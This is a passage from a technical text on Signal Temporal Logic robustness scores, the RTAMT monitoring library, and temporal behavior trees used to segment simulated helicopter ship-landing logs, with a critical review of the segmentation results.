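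### Where the score misleads

The score of an "always" formula depends only on the worst instant. A helicopter with margins of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 metres during a hold scores the same as one with margins of 1.9, 1.9 and 0.2, although the second flew far better for most of the hold. If a requirement covers a whole two-minute landing, one sample out of about 25,000 can set the score, and improving the controller's performance at every other instant will not change it.

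Another problem is that the size of the score depends on the choice of units when a formula combines different quantities. Suppose the helicopter arrives above the deck with a position margin of 0.5 metres and a heading margin of 4 degrees. The score is the smaller number, 0.5. If the log records headings in radians, the heading margin becomes 0.07, and so does the score. The verdict stays the same because it depends only on the score's sign.

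The stabilised-approach formula has the same weakness. The margin for *onPath* cannot exceed one dot, while the margin for the sink rate can be hundreds of feet per minute. The sink rate will therefore almost never determine the score on a stable approach, even when it is closer to its limit in practical terms.

Engineers can divide each margin by its tolerance. With tolerances of 2 metres and 10 degrees, the two margins above the deck become 0.25 and 0.4. Dividing by the expected measurement error is more useful for deciding whether to trust a verdict. With expected errors of 0.3 metres and 1 degree, the margins become about 1.7 and 4. The position could then be wrong by about 1.7 times its expected error before the verdict changed. With either method, engineers have to choose the reference values and record them with the score.

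Finally, a margin in metres contains no information about time. Under the rule ◇[0,30 s] *diagonalBehind*, suppose one helicopter comes within two metres of the hold point after 10 seconds and another after 29. If both stay within two metres and their closest distance before the deadline is one metre, both score 1 metre, although a two-second delay would have made the second helicopter fail.

### Averages and time margins

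Averaging the margins is one remedy for the worst-instant problem. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) use an averaged score in a controller that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. If the formula contains no "or", the planning problem becomes a convex quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently.

However, a plain average can be positive even when the trajectory violates the formula. If the fifth distance in the hold example is 2.1 metres, the margins in the best window are 0.5, 1 and −0.1. Their average is about 0.47, although the helicopter never completed the hold. An engineer could use the minimum to decide whether a flight passed and the average to compare the flights that did.

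Donzé and Maler propose *time robustness* to account for lateness. For an atomic proposition, the backward-looking version measures how long the proposition has kept its current truth value, with a positive sign if it is true and a negative sign if it is false. The usual minimum and maximum rules then give the score of the whole formula. At the 30-second deadline, the first helicopter scores 20 seconds and the second scores 1 second, because that is how long each has been in position. A delay shorter than a helicopter's score would leave its verdict unchanged.

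A forward-looking version measures how long the present truth value will last, and protects against events that come too early. It also measures how late a failed flight was, so a helicopter that arrives after 32 seconds with a 30-second deadline scores −2 seconds.

Time robustness ignores distance, so a helicopter 1.99 metres from the hold point counts the same as one exactly on it. It also jumps whenever a proposition changes between true and false, which Donzé and Maler consider unavoidable. One noisy reading outside the two-metre limit at 29.5 seconds would halve the second helicopter's time score. Time robustness does not solve the worst-instant problem either. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) includes a case in which one failed subtask determines the time score even though the vehicle completed the other.

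The engineer must also decide which delays to consider. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) distinguishes shifts that move all signals together from shifts that move them separately. A landing that starts late shifts all the signals together. If the ship's position reaches the monitor late over a radio link while the helicopter's arrives on time, the signals shift separately, and the monitor compares positions from different moments.

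Donzé and Maler also combine the two kinds of margin. The engineer chooses a spatial margin, such as 0.5 metres, and computes the time score for staying within 1.5 metres instead of 2. Repeating this for other spatial margins gives a curve showing how much delay the flight can tolerate at each one. The curve contains more information than a single number but makes flights harder to rank.

### RTAMT

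RTAMT (Real-Time Analog Monitoring Tool) is a Python library that computes the ordinary spatial score from a formula and a series of time-stamped values. It comes from researchers at Toyota and AIT, including Ničković, who helped create STL. Ničković and Yamaguchi (2020) presented the first version in *RTAMT*. The library works on finished recordings or live data, and connects to the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common software framework for robots, and to the simulation program Simulink.

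For live data, RTAMT accepts only formulas that depend on a limited span of future data, so the hold formula would need a deadline on "eventually" to be monitored in flight.

A monitor's speed depends largely on how it finds the minimum in each window. A simple program for the five-second hold would examine about 1,000 values for each of about 25,000 samples, or 25 million in all. RTAMT's continuous-time monitors use a sliding-window algorithm instead. When a new value is lower than earlier ones in the window, the earlier ones can never be the minimum again, so an algorithm of this kind can drop them from its list of candidates. Each sample enters the list once and leaves it at most once.

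Yamaguchi and colleagues report that the slowest configuration, which runs in continuous time and entirely in Python, takes about 0.5 milliseconds per sample. A version with its core in C++ was roughly ten times faster than Python in a test of live monitoring, with windows from 100 to a million time units. Samples in the landing logs are five milliseconds apart, so even the slow version would keep up on the test computer. But that computer was a ten-core desktop with 128 gigabytes of memory, and an average time does not establish the worst-case limit a flight computer needs.

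The same researchers show why a numerical score is more useful than a true-or-false verdict during development. They ran 16 simulations of an aircraft's elevator control system with different pilot commands and mapped how the score changed. They then used an optimisation program to search for commands that lowered the score until the system violated its requirement. A true-or-false verdict would not have shown which passing runs were closer to failure.

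RTAMT also supports a variant of STL that separates a system's inputs from its outputs, which helps with rules of the form "if this happens, respond". Suppose an aircraft is 0.2 dots outside the path limit, every other condition is met, and the crew does not go around. The ordinary score for the go-around rule is −0.2, because the smallest change that would satisfy the rule is to move the aircraft back within the limit. If the engineer treats the aircraft's state as a fixed input, the score depends only on the missing go-around. If the approach was never unstable, this second score is +∞, which shows that the flight did not test the rule.

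## Dividing a trajectory into the phases of a manoeuvre

A single STL formula can cover the whole ship landing. Let *behind* mean that the helicopter is at the hold point, *hold* that it is there with its heading and speed matched to the ship's, *above* that it is over the touchdown point with its heading aligned, and *down* that it has descended. The formula is then

◇(*behind* ∧ ◇[1,∞) (□[0,1000] *hold* ∧ ◇[1001,∞) (*above* ∧ ◇[1,∞) *down*)))

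where the intervals count samples, at 200 a second.

If a landing scores −0.6, the helicopter may have stopped short of the hold point, drifted during the hold or missed the touchdown point. A tool could record which state supplied the −0.6, since the minimum and maximum rules always pass on a value from one state, but that wouldn't identify the phase. If the helicopter was 2.6 metres from the hold point in that state, it may have been arriving late or leaving early, and the log doesn't mark where the hold began.

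Schirmer and colleagues introduced *temporal behavior trees* in 2024 to keep the phases separate in the specification. An algorithm can then find where each phase began and ended, and score each phase separately.

### From plans to specifications

Game developers first used behavior trees to animate characters that perform complex sequences of actions. Roboticists adopted them because they are easy to read and to assemble from smaller trees. A behavior tree is a plan whose end nodes, called leaves, are actions such as "move to the hold point". The nodes above the leaves control the order of the actions. A sequence node runs its children from left to right. A fallback node switches to another child if the current one fails. In an example from Schirmer and colleagues, a helicopter first tries to approach a ship from straight behind. If it can't reach or keep that position, it switches to a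 diagonal approach.

A temporal behavior tree has the same structure, but each leaf holds a formula that describes success instead of an action. The diagonal, or 45-degree, landing has four leaves:

| Phase | Formula |
|---|---|
| Move to the hold point | ◇ *behind* |
| Hold | □[0,1000] *hold* |
| Move to the touchdown point | ◇ *above* |
| Descend | ◇ *down* |

The full specification has a fallback node with four manoeuvres (straight-in, lateral, 45-degree and oblique), followed by a shared descent leaf. The manoeuvres differ in where the helicopter waits and which direction it points.

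If a behavior tree already controls the vehicle, engineers can reuse its structure and only have to write the formulas. They don't have to specify when each phase ends, because the algorithm works this out from the trace. The algorithm therefore doesn't rely on the controller's record of what it was doing, which might be wrong for the flights that engineers need to explain.

### The operators

As before, σ[i:] is the trace σ without its first i states. The opening stretch σ[:u] consists of the first u + 1 states, so σ[:u] and σ[u+1:] together make up the whole trace. With this notation, the definitions in Schirmer's thesis are:

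| Node | σ satisfies it when | Score ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf(φ) | σ satisfies the formula φ | ρ(φ, σ) |
| Seq(A, B) | for some u, σ[:u] satisfies A and σ[u+1:] satisfies B | the maximum over u of: the smaller of the two parts' scores |
| Fback(A, B, …) | for some i, σ[i:] satisfies at least one child | the maximum over i and over the children |
| Par[M](A, B, …) | σ satisfies at least M of the children | the M-th largest of the children's scores |
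| Tout[t](A) | σ has at most t states, and σ[:u] satisfies A for some u | the maximum over u, or −∞ if σ has more than t states |
| Repeat[n](A) | σ splits into at most n consecutive parts that each satisfy A | the maximum over the splits of: the lowest score among the parts |

The scores follow the same minimum and maximum rules as in STL. Schirmer extends his theorem linking verdict and score so that it also covers trees. The extended theorem has the same problem with negation when the score is zero.

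The sequence node cuts the trace in two. Logicians call this operation "chop", and Schirmer and colleagues attribute it to 1983 work by Halpern, Manna and Moszkowski. A sequence with more than two children is shorthand for nested two-child sequences.

The parallel node applies all its children to the same stretch of the trajectory and takes the M-th highest of their scores. If three children score 0.5, −0.2 and 1.1, the node scores 0.5 when M is 2 and −0.2 when M is 3. The node works like "or" when M is 1 and like "and" when M equals the number of children.

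The fallback node is less strict than its counterpart in a behavior tree. The vehicle doesn't have to try the first child before the second, and any number of states may pass before the chosen child begins. These skipped states can include an abandoned attempt, such as a straight-in approach that the helicopter breaks off before landing diagonally. The fallback places no requirements on them, so a rule for the whole flight has to go higher in the tree, as in Par[2](□¬*obstacle*, *landing*).

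The table's meaning for the repeat node matches Schirmer's true-or-false definition. His step-by-step rule for the score, however, assigns +∞ to whatever remains of the trace after n repetitions. Repeat[1](□*q*) should mean the same as □*q*, but under this rule a trace gets a positive score if *q* holds with some margin in the first state and fails in all the others. This problem doesn't arise when n has no limit, because the repetitions must then continue to the end of the trace.

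### The timeout correction

The table gives a corrected definition of the timeout. In 2024, Schirmer and colleagues defined Tout[t](A) as true if the first t states satisfy A or, when the trace is shorter than t, if the whole trace satisfies A. Schirmer later found a trace that passed under this definition but should have failed.

His specification is Seq(Tout[10](◇*a*), Tout[10](◇*b*)), which allows ten steps for *a* and then ten more for *b*. The trace has 30 states, with *a* true at state 9 and *b* true at state 25. Even if the first phase takes all ten steps, *b* is due by state 20, so the trace should fail.

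The old definition accepts the trajectory with a cut after state 20. The left part has 20 states, but the timeout covers only the first ten, so *a* at state 9 satisfies it and states 11 to 20 go unchecked. The right part starts at state 21, so *b* occurs in its fifth state, well within the limit. Under this definition, a helicopter could wait for any length of time between two phases and still meet both deadlines.

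The 2026 definition limits the length of the stretch itself. Two stretches of at most ten states each cannot cover a trace of 30 states, so the trace has no valid cut and fails.

With this fix, the same tree rejects every trace with more than 20 states, even if *a* and *b* both occur early, because the phases of a sequence have to cover the whole trace. If the recording continues after the manoeuvre, engineers have to add a final leaf that accepts anything: Seq(Tout[10](◇*a*), Tout[10](◇*b*), *true*).

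The new definition weakens timeouts around "always", because A only has to hold on some opening stretch of the trace, which can be a single state. Tout[10](□*q*) is true of any trace with up to ten states if *q* holds in the first one, whereas the old definition required *q* to hold in all of them. Writing the duration into the formula, as in □[0,9] *q*, avoids this.

Schirmer also suggests Fback(Tout[t](*landing*), *contingency*) for the rule that the aircraft must land within t steps or activate a contingency. But a fallback can skip states, so the time limit starts at the beginning of whichever part of the trajectory is checked against *landing*. A helicopter that circles for an hour and then completes the landing sequence within t steps therefore satisfies the tree. Replacing the fallback with Par[1] would apply the limit from the first state.

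### A property that STL cannot express

Limiting the length of a stretch also makes it possible to count states in pairs. An example is the property "*p* holds in every second state", meaning states 1, 3, 5 and so on, with no condition on the states between them.

An obvious temporal-logic formula, which requires *p* in the first state and again two states after any state where it holds, is too strict. If *p* also holds in state 2, the formula requires it in states 4, 6 and 8, where the property allows anything.

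Pierre Wolper proved in 1983 that no formula of linear temporal logic can express this property, and Schirmer extends the argument to STL on finite traces. Take a trace in which *p* holds for i states, fails once and then holds again. Whether the trace has the property depends only on whether the failure falls on an odd or an even state. But a formula can cover only a fixed number of steps ahead, say l. For every i greater than l, the formula gives the same verdict, so it must be wrong either when the failure falls on an odd state or when it falls on an even one. Bounded intervals don't help, because □[0,3] *p* is just shorthand for *p* holding now and in each of the next three states.

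A temporal behavior tree can express the property as

Repeat[∞](Seq(Tout[1](*p*), Tout[1](*true*)))

Each timeout covers exactly one state, so the sequence takes two states at a time and checks *p* in the first. This tree also rejects every trace with an odd number of states, because the last *true* has no state left to cover. In the 2024 version, timeouts did not yet limit the length of a stretch, so the tree instead used a formula that is true only in the last state.

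Every STL formula can serve as a single leaf, and temporal behavior trees are strictly more expressive than STL. STL can still express the ship-landing specification of Schirmer and colleagues, although they write that it cannot because it has no operator for cutting a trace. The long nested formula for the diagonal landing has the same verdict and score as the sequence of four leaves, and engineers could join one such formula for each manoeuvre with "or". For this landing, the practical advantage of the tree is that an algorithm can assign stretches of the trace to its separate parts.

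### Segmentation as a graph

Such an assignment is a *segmentation*. Schirmer defines it as a graph whose points are triples (subtree, start, end). The top triple pairs the whole tree with the whole trace. Arrows lead from each triple to the triples below it:

- A sequence has two arrows, to neighbouring stretches that together cover its own.
- A fallback has one arrow, to the chosen child and the state where that child begins.
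- A parallel node has M arrows, all to children with the same stretch.
- A timeout has one arrow, to a stretch with the same start and possibly an earlier end. If its own stretch is too long, it has none.
- A repeat node has one arrow for each repetition.

The graph contains only the triples needed. It has no loops because every arrow goes from a tree to a smaller part of that tree.

In Schirmer's example, a trace has 100 states and the tree accepts the leaves φ₁ and φ₂ in either order. The fallback skips the first 14 states and chooses φ₂ followed by φ₁. It assigns states 15 to 31 to φ₂ and states 32 to 100 to φ₁.

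Each leaf gets the score of its formula on its own stretch, and every other node gets the lowest score among the nodes its arrows lead to. If all the timeouts are long enough, the score of the whole segmentation is therefore the score of its lowest-scoring leaf. An *optimal* segmentation has the highest possible score, and Schirmer proves that this score equals the robustness of the tree.

This makes a negative verdict stronger than a positive one, because it rules out every way of dividing the trace. A positive verdict shows only that some division satisfies the tree, which may not be the one the pilot or controller intended.

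### A worked example

Take the tree Seq(◇*p*, □*q*) and a trace of five samples:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of *p* | −2 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −3 |
| Margin of *q* | −4 | −3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

If both parts must contain at least one sample, the trace can be cut in four places. For each cut, "eventually *p*" scores the highest *p* margin on the left, and "always *q*" scores the lowest *q* margin on the right:

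| Cut after sample | ◇*p* | □*q* | Score of the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The trace satisfies the tree with a score of 1, but two cuts are equally good. A tool has to pick one of them, so an engineer shouldn't treat the boundary it reports as the exact moment the phase changed.

If the last *q* margin is −0.5 instead of 1, the four scores become −3, −1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the trace fails with a score of −0.5. In both of the best segmentations, ◇*p* scores 1 and □*q* scores −0.5, so the fault is in the "always *q*" leaf. Here the choice of cut doesn't change which leaf is at fault, because the last sample belongs to □*q* whichever cut the tool chooses.

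Schirmer's sequence allows the right part to be empty. If a tool also treats "always" as true when there are no states to check, a cut after sample 5 turns the failed trace into a success with a score of 1. Requiring both parts to be non-empty prevents this. In their later work on repair, Schirmer and colleagues rule it out by requiring every cut to fall before the final state.

The example also shows a weakness in this type of specification. Moving the cut later can never lower either leaf's score, because "eventually *p*" gets more samples in which to succeed and "always *q*" gets fewer in which to fail. The latest possible cut is therefore always among the best, and it leaves only one sample for "always *q*". In effect, the tree requires *p* at some point before the end and *q* at the end.

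A fixed duration solves this. If the second leaf is □[0,1] *q*, it requires two samples, so a cut after sample 4 scores −∞. The cut after sample 3 is then the single best cut, scoring 1 for the original trace and −0.5 for the changed one. The hold in the ship landing has a fixed duration like this.

### Computing the best segmentation

Trying every possible division works for five samples but not for a flight log. The longest of the eight landing logs has 25,313 entries, so there are about 2.7 trillion ways to divide it into four non-empty phases. A fifth phase would raise that to about 17 quadrillion.

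Many of these divisions share parts. For example, the score of the hold between entries 8,000 and 9,200 is the same wherever the descent begins. Schirmer and colleagues therefore use dynamic programming, which solves each smaller problem once and stores the answer. Their table has an entry for each combination of subtree, start and end. The rule for a sequence is

ρ(Seq(A, B), i, j) = max over u from i to j of min(ρ(A, i, u), ρ(B, u+1, j))

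where i and j are the first and last states of the stretch. The algorithm starts with the whole tree and the whole trace. When it needs the score of a smaller part, it looks in the table and computes the score only if the entry is empty.

The algorithm also uses the completed table to find the cuts. It keeps a list of triples to process, which at first contains only the whole tree with the whole trace. For a sequence, it finds the cut with the highest stored score and adds the two resulting triples to the list. For a fallback, it finds the best child and starting state. For a parallel node, it takes the M children with the highest scores. It doesn't divide leaves, and the segmentation is complete when the list is empty.

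In the worked example, this means looking up the four scores, choosing the cut after sample 3 or sample 4, and assigning the two parts to the two leaves.

The table has up to N² entries for each subtree, where N is the length of the trace. Finding the best cut for one entry can take up to N steps, so the total time grows at most with the cube of the trace length and linearly with the size of the tree. The longest landing log has about 320 million pairs of start and end points for each subtree. Schirmer and colleagues call the exact method "forbiddingly expensive" for traces of this kind, and they analysed the flight logs with faster approximations.

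Some trees take much less computation. If a tree is a single sequence of leaves, every remaining part of the sequence runs to the end of the trace, so the algorithm doesn't have to check other end points. It does have to check them for the full landing tree, because the shared descent follows the four manoeuvres and each manoeuvre can end at any state.

The tool by Schirmer and colleagues prints one line for each node. In their example, the line for the root gives a start of 0, an end of 506 and a value of 0.498, so the landing passed. The lines for the leaves show which phase limited that value. To use the tool, an engineer writes two functions in Rust, one that reads the log and one that builds the tree.

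### Alternative segmentations

A single optimal segmentation can be misleading when another has nearly the same score. Suppose a drone should visit point A and then point B, so the tree is Seq(◇*atA*, ◇*atB*). The margins, in metres, are:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of *atA* | −0.4 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Margin of *atB* | −3 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |

The drone narrowly misses A, reaches B, reaches A and then narrowly misses B. The best cut comes after sample 1 and scores −0.4. With this cut, the fault lies in the leaf for A, although the drone reaches A later. A cut after sample 3 scores −0.5 and puts the fault in the leaf for B. The drone visits both points in the wrong order, which an engineer can see only by comparing the two segmentations.

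A difference of only ten centimetres decides which leaf gets the blame, so the choice of scale can change the result. If the tolerance is 1 metre at A and 2 metres at B, dividing each margin by its tolerance changes the −0.5 at B to −0.25. The cut after sample 3 is then the best, and the blame moves to B.

The tool prints three alternatives by default and computes them without a new table. The engineer can set how far the boundaries must move and how much the score of at least one segment must change. Without such limits, moving the end of a segment from entry 506 to 505 would count as an alternative. If the required shift is longer than the trace, the tool has to use different leaves, such as those of another manoeuvre.

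Alternatives are also useful for successful landings. An engineer can accept only positive scores and require a shift as long as the hold to find out whether the helicopter could have started its move to the deck much earlier or later.

The formal definition in Schirmer's thesis doesn't quite match this purpose, because it allows an alternative if the set of triples differs *or* if a boundary has moved far enough. Moving a boundary always changes the set of triples, so the distance limit has no effect. The tool's description requires the boundaries to move, which is clearly the intention.

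### How the tree decides what can be blamed

A segmentation can trace a failure only to a whole leaf, so the engineer chooses the possible explanations when writing the tree. Schirmer points out that combining the first two leaves of the landing into ◇□[0,1000] *behind* would produce three segments instead of four. A negative score for the combined leaf would not show whether the helicopter failed to reach the hold point or failed to stay there.

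Splitting a leaf can also change the requirement. Take the earlier log of six samples at the hold point, with margins of −3, −1, 0.5, 1, 0.2 and −0.4 metres. As a single leaf, ◇□[0,2] *diagonalBehind* scores 0.2, the lowest margin in samples 3 to 5. Schirmer treats the two-leaf tree Seq(◇*diagonalBehind*, □[0,2] *diagonalBehind*) as the counterpart of such a formula, but here it scores −0.4. The sample in which the helicopter arrives belongs to the first leaf and cannot also count towards the hold. With a cut after sample 3, the hold has to cover samples 4 to 6, and sample 6 is outside the limit. The difference of one sample is only five milliseconds at 200 samples a second, but in a log with few samples it can reverse the verdict.

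An engineer can split an "always" leaf by condition without changing the verdict or the score. The hold requires the right position, heading and speed, so a negative score could come from any of the three. The engineer can replace the leaf with a parallel node that requires three "always" leaves, one for each condition. The segmentation then shows each condition separately.

Splitting a requirement into separate leaves doesn't work for "eventually". The move to the touchdown point requires the helicopter to be above the deck and aligned with the ship at the same moment. Two separate leaves would accept a helicopter that is aligned on the way but not when it arrives above the deck.

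A rule for the whole flight, such as □¬*obstacle*, can similarly be one leaf above the landing tree, so that a collision counts against the flight as a whole. It can instead be copied into each phase. The segmentation then shows in which phase a collision happened, but a negative leaf may mean either a collision or a failed manoeuvre.

### Timed pattern matching

Timed pattern matching also looks for stretches of a log that fit a specification. *Efficient Online Timed Pattern Matching by Automata-Based Skipping* (Waga, Hasuo and Suenaga, 2017) defines the problem as finding all intervals on which a log satisfies a specification. In this version, the log is a series of time-stamped events, and the specification is a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks that limit when it may move from one state to the next. *MONAA* (2018), which presents a tool for the same problem, defines the output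 as the set of pairs (t, t′) for which the automaton accepts the part of the log between t and t′.

The two methods differ most when a manoeuvre fails. If a helicopter never stays in position for five seconds, a search for five-second holds returns nothing. Segmentation still assigns part of the trajectory to the hold, gives that part a negative score and shows how close the helicopter came to succeeding.

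When the manoeuvre succeeds, pattern matching can return more matches than an engineer wants. Suppose the helicopter is in position for 1,200 consecutive samples, or six seconds, and the pattern is any stretch of at least 1,001 samples in position. The log then contains 20,100 matching stretches, all from the same hold. A segmentation instead assigns one stretch to the hold and fits it together with the phases before and after.

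Pattern matching is better suited than segmentation to searching a large archive for every occurrence of an event. It can also be fast, because the algorithm can skip positions where no match can begin. Waga and colleagues identify these positions from what the program has already read, using a technique adapted from text search. Segmentation can't skip the stretches that fail, because it has to score them.

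This contrast applies to pattern matching with yes-or-no results. *Online Quantitative Timed Pattern Matching with Semiring-Valued Weighted Automata* (2019) extends pattern matching to numerical results, which reduces the difference for a single phase.

### Other ways to explain a failed formula

Several methods explain without a tree why a trace violates a formula. One approach is to look for the readings responsible for the violation. Ferrère, Maler and Ničković (2015), in *Trace Diagnostics Using Temporal Implicants*, do this by applying to traces the logical idea of an implicant, a set of facts that is enough to settle whether a formula is true.

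In the failed version of the six-sample hold, with margins of −3, −1, 0.5, 1, −0.1 and −0.4, samples 2 and 5 are enough to explain the failure, because every group of three consecutive samples contains one of them. A segmentation would also show that the helicopter was still arriving at sample 2 and already leaving at sample 5.

*Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties* (2022) instead uses a catalogue of possible causes. Each cause is a logical formula that describes a pattern in the signal, such as a steady decrease where the requirement expects a spike. The researchers used the logic solver Z3 to verify that any trace showing the cause violates the requirement, but this doesn't establish that every violation has a cause in the catalogue.

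Diagnosis can also happen during the run. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) proposes two monitors that track the causes of a verdict, one giving true-or-false results and the other giving numbers. The paper presents them as more informative than monitors that report only robustness, and proves how the two kinds are related.

These methods suit requirements without distinct phases, such as a speed limit, for which a tree would have only one leaf. They can also be used after segmentation. Once segmentation has identified the hold as the failed phase of a landing, an engineer can apply one of them to the hold's formula and its 1,000 or so samples, instead of to the formula for the whole landing and all 25,000 samples.

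## Segmenting long flight logs, and what it showed

The exact segmentation algorithm is too slow for a landing log with about 25,000 entries. Schirmer and colleagues' tool has two optional settings that speed up the algorithm. Subsampling shortens the log before the algorithm starts. Lazy evaluation stops the search at the first division of the log that satisfies the tree.

### Subsampling

At 200 samples a second, neighbouring states in a landing log are almost identical. While a helicopter flies to the hold point, its log may record thousands of consecutive states without any atomic proposition changing truth value. Subsampling divides the log into blocks of equal length and keeps only the first state of each. The length of a block is the *stride*.

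Every proposition must keep the same truth value throughout each block. The stride must also divide the length of the log and all the time limits in the tree, because the tool shortens those limits by the same factor. With a stride of 200, for example, □[0,1000] *hold* becomes □[0,5] *hold*.

A stride of 25 saves a lot of work by cutting a log from 25,313 entries to 1,013 states and the number of possible stretches from about 320 million to half a million. A stride of 200 leaves 127 states and about 8,000 stretches.

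Schirmer proves that if the reduced trace satisfies the reduced tree, the full trace satisfies the original tree. A failure doesn't carry over in the same way. His counterexample has six states and the tree Seq(◇*p*, ◇*p*), which requires *p* to occur in each of two consecutive parts:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | false | false | true | true | false | false |
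| Kept with a stride of 2 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The full trace passes with a cut after state 3, because *p* is true in state 3 on the left and in state 4 on the right. The reduced trace contains only states 1, 3 and 5. Of these, *p* is true only in state 3, which can't belong to both parts, so the reduced trace fails.

The cause is the sequence node. In the full log a phase can end in the middle of a block, but in the reduced trace it can end only at the edge of one. The same thing can happen in a ship landing. Suppose the helicopter stays in position for exactly six seconds, or 1,200 samples. In the full log, the arrival needs one sample and the hold needs 1,001, so the log passes. With a stride of 200, the stay shrinks to six states. The hold needs all six, which leaves none for the arrival, so the reduced trace fails.

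An "until" formula whose interval starts later than zero can cause the opposite and more dangerous error. For example, on the states *p*, *p*, *p*, *q*, *q*, *q*, the formula □((*p* U[3,3] *q*) ∨ *q*) fails at state 2, because *p* stops holding before the required *q* at state 5. But with a stride of 3, only *p*, *q* remains, which satisfies the reduced formula. Schirmer's theorem therefore excludes such intervals.

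The tool treats a combined condition as one proposition, which allows longer strides. For example, if the heading drifts out of tolerance while the helicopter is still far from the hold point, the combined condition for the hold stays false, so the block remains valid.

The requirement is still strict. One stride applies to the whole log, so a jump in satellite position that flips a proposition for a single sample would force the stride down to 1 and remove the saving. Every change must also fall exactly on the edge of a block. In the ship study the strides ranged from 25 to 200 samples, and a continuous movement would be very unlikely to meet this condition in eight logs unless the simulator updated the logged values in steps. Schirmer and colleagues don't discuss this. The lengths of the shortest and longest logs, 22,046 and 25,313, also aren't multiples of 25. If the tool only approximates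 the condition, the proof doesn't strictly cover the passes the tool reports.

Subsampling also changes the score, because the margin can vary while the truth value stays constant. Over a given stretch, an "always" formula may score too high if the worst sample is left out, and an "eventually" formula may score too low if the best one is.

### Lazy evaluation

The exact algorithm searches for the division with the highest score, but any division scoring zero or more shows that the trace passes. Lazy evaluation replaces the minimum and maximum functions with versions that can pause. Each returns a provisional value and resumes only if the rest of the calculation needs another.

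The specification allows the helicopter to be up to one metre from the touchdown point. In one simulated landing, for example, lazy evaluation gave the descent a score of 0.05, which corresponds to 95 centimetres. Without lazy evaluation, the search continued to a state 51 centimetres away, which scored 0.49. Both scores mean that the descent succeeded, and Schirmer proves that the two methods always agree on whether a trace passes.

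Lazy evaluation saves little time on a failed trace, because the algorithm has to rule out every division before it can report a failure. In the ship study it also returned −∞ for each failed landing, which doesn't show how close the landing came to passing. An engineer could use lazy evaluation to sort a large set of logs into passes and failures, then run the slower calculation on the failures and on any passes whose margin matters.

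### Eight ship landings

A colleague at DLR supplied logs of eight simulated landings, one for each combination of four manoeuvres and two wind directions. The tool had to choose the best-fitting branch of the tree without being given the name of the manoeuvre. Schirmer and colleagues then looked for the phase with the lowest score. They ran the tool on a single thread of a 2.5 GHz processor.

| Manoeuvre flown | Wind from | Stride | Time (s) | Manoeuvre chosen | Worst phase | Score | Lazy score |
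|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45-degree | front | 50 | 4 | 45-degree | descent | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 45-degree | side | 200 | under 1 | 45-degree | descent | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Lateral | front | 100 | under 1 | lateral | descent | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Lateral | side | 100 | under 1 | lateral | descent | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Oblique | front | 25 | 29 | 45-degree | move to position | −0.58 | −∞ |
| Oblique | side | 25 | 28 | 45-degree | move to position | −0.34 | −∞ |
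| Straight-in | front | 200 | under 1 | straight-in | descent | −0.60 | −∞ |
| Straight-in | side | 200 | under 1 | straight-in | descent | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The times are for subsampling alone. The original table prints the shortest as "< 0", presumably meaning less than one second. Adding lazy evaluation cut the four-second run to under a second but made no difference to the two slowest runs.

The tool identified the manoeuvre correctly in six of the eight landings. This is the study's best check on the method, because the intended manoeuvre was known independently of the segmentation.

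Descent was the worst phase in all six, which Schirmer and colleagues consider plausible given the wind and waves near the deck. The tolerances may also contribute. The descent has a one-metre limit, so it can score at most 1, while a hold point with a two-metre limit can score up to 2. A helicopter 60 centimetres off target in both phases would score 0.4 for the descent and 1.4 for the hold point, so the descent would look worse despite the equal error.

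The researchers also conclude that the wind did not have a major effect, but one landing per combination is too few to support this. The straight-in landing with a headwind scored 0.82 lower than the one with a crosswind, and it isn't possible to tell from the data whether the wind caused the difference.

That straight-in landing failed because the helicopter was at least 1.6 metres from the touchdown point in every state assigned to the descent. The failure is probably real, although any failure on a reduced trace is provisional. If the blocks meet the theorem's condition, any approach to within a metre would appear in at least one kept state. For the full log to pass, the helicopter would have to have come that close only during a one-second block that an earlier phase also needed. The size of the miss is less certain, because the helicopter may have come closer between two kept states.

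### The oblique landings

In the 45-degree and oblique manoeuvres, the helicopter waits at the same point diagonally behind the ship. Its heading is aligned with the ship's in the 45-degree manoeuvre and at an angle to it in the oblique one. The tool classed both oblique landings as failed 45-degree landings.

To find out why, Schirmer and colleagues used the tool to generate an alternative segmentation with the leaves of another manoeuvre. This oblique segmentation had a lower score and placed the hold away from the line that marks the correct position. From the scores, they concluded that the controller had not turned the helicopter far enough to the oblique heading required by the specification, so the flight was closer to a 45-degree landing.

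This explains the choice of manoeuvre better than it explains the negative score. The worst phase was the move to position, whose formula concerns only position and is the same for both manoeuvres. The heading could have lowered that score indirectly if the algorithm had to start the hold before the helicopter arrived to find a period with a suitable heading. The scores of the other leaves would help settle this, but the published table gives only the worst one. A controller that worked as its designers intended could also have received the same classification if the specification's heading tolerance was too narrow.

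The oblique failures are also provisional, but a stride of 25 can introduce only a small error in the hold. A stay must last at least 1,002 samples in the full log, including the arrival, and at least 42 blocks, or 1,050 samples, in the reduced trace. If every stay consists of whole blocks, the results can differ only for a stay of exactly 1,025 samples, or about 5.1 seconds.

Segmenting the full log would remove the doubt but take much longer. Halving the stride from 50 to 25 raised the run time from 4 to 29 seconds, although the two runs used different logs. This is close to the eightfold increase expected if run time grows with the cube of the trace length. At that rate, a full oblique log would take about five days. A stride of 5 would take about an hour and let the phases change at five times as many places as a stride of 25.

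### Novice drone pilots

Human pilots' flights are harder to segment than an automatic controller's, because people miss targets and collide with things in ways nobody planned. The data for the second study came from an experiment that Byeon, Choi and colleagues describe in *Stochastic-Skill-Level-Based Shared Control for Human Training in Urban Air Mobility Scenario*. Novices used a game controller to fly a simulated multi-rotor aircraft along an S-shaped path between two buildings. They had to pass through six waypoints and then approach a landing area. Anyone who missed a waypoint carried on to the next.

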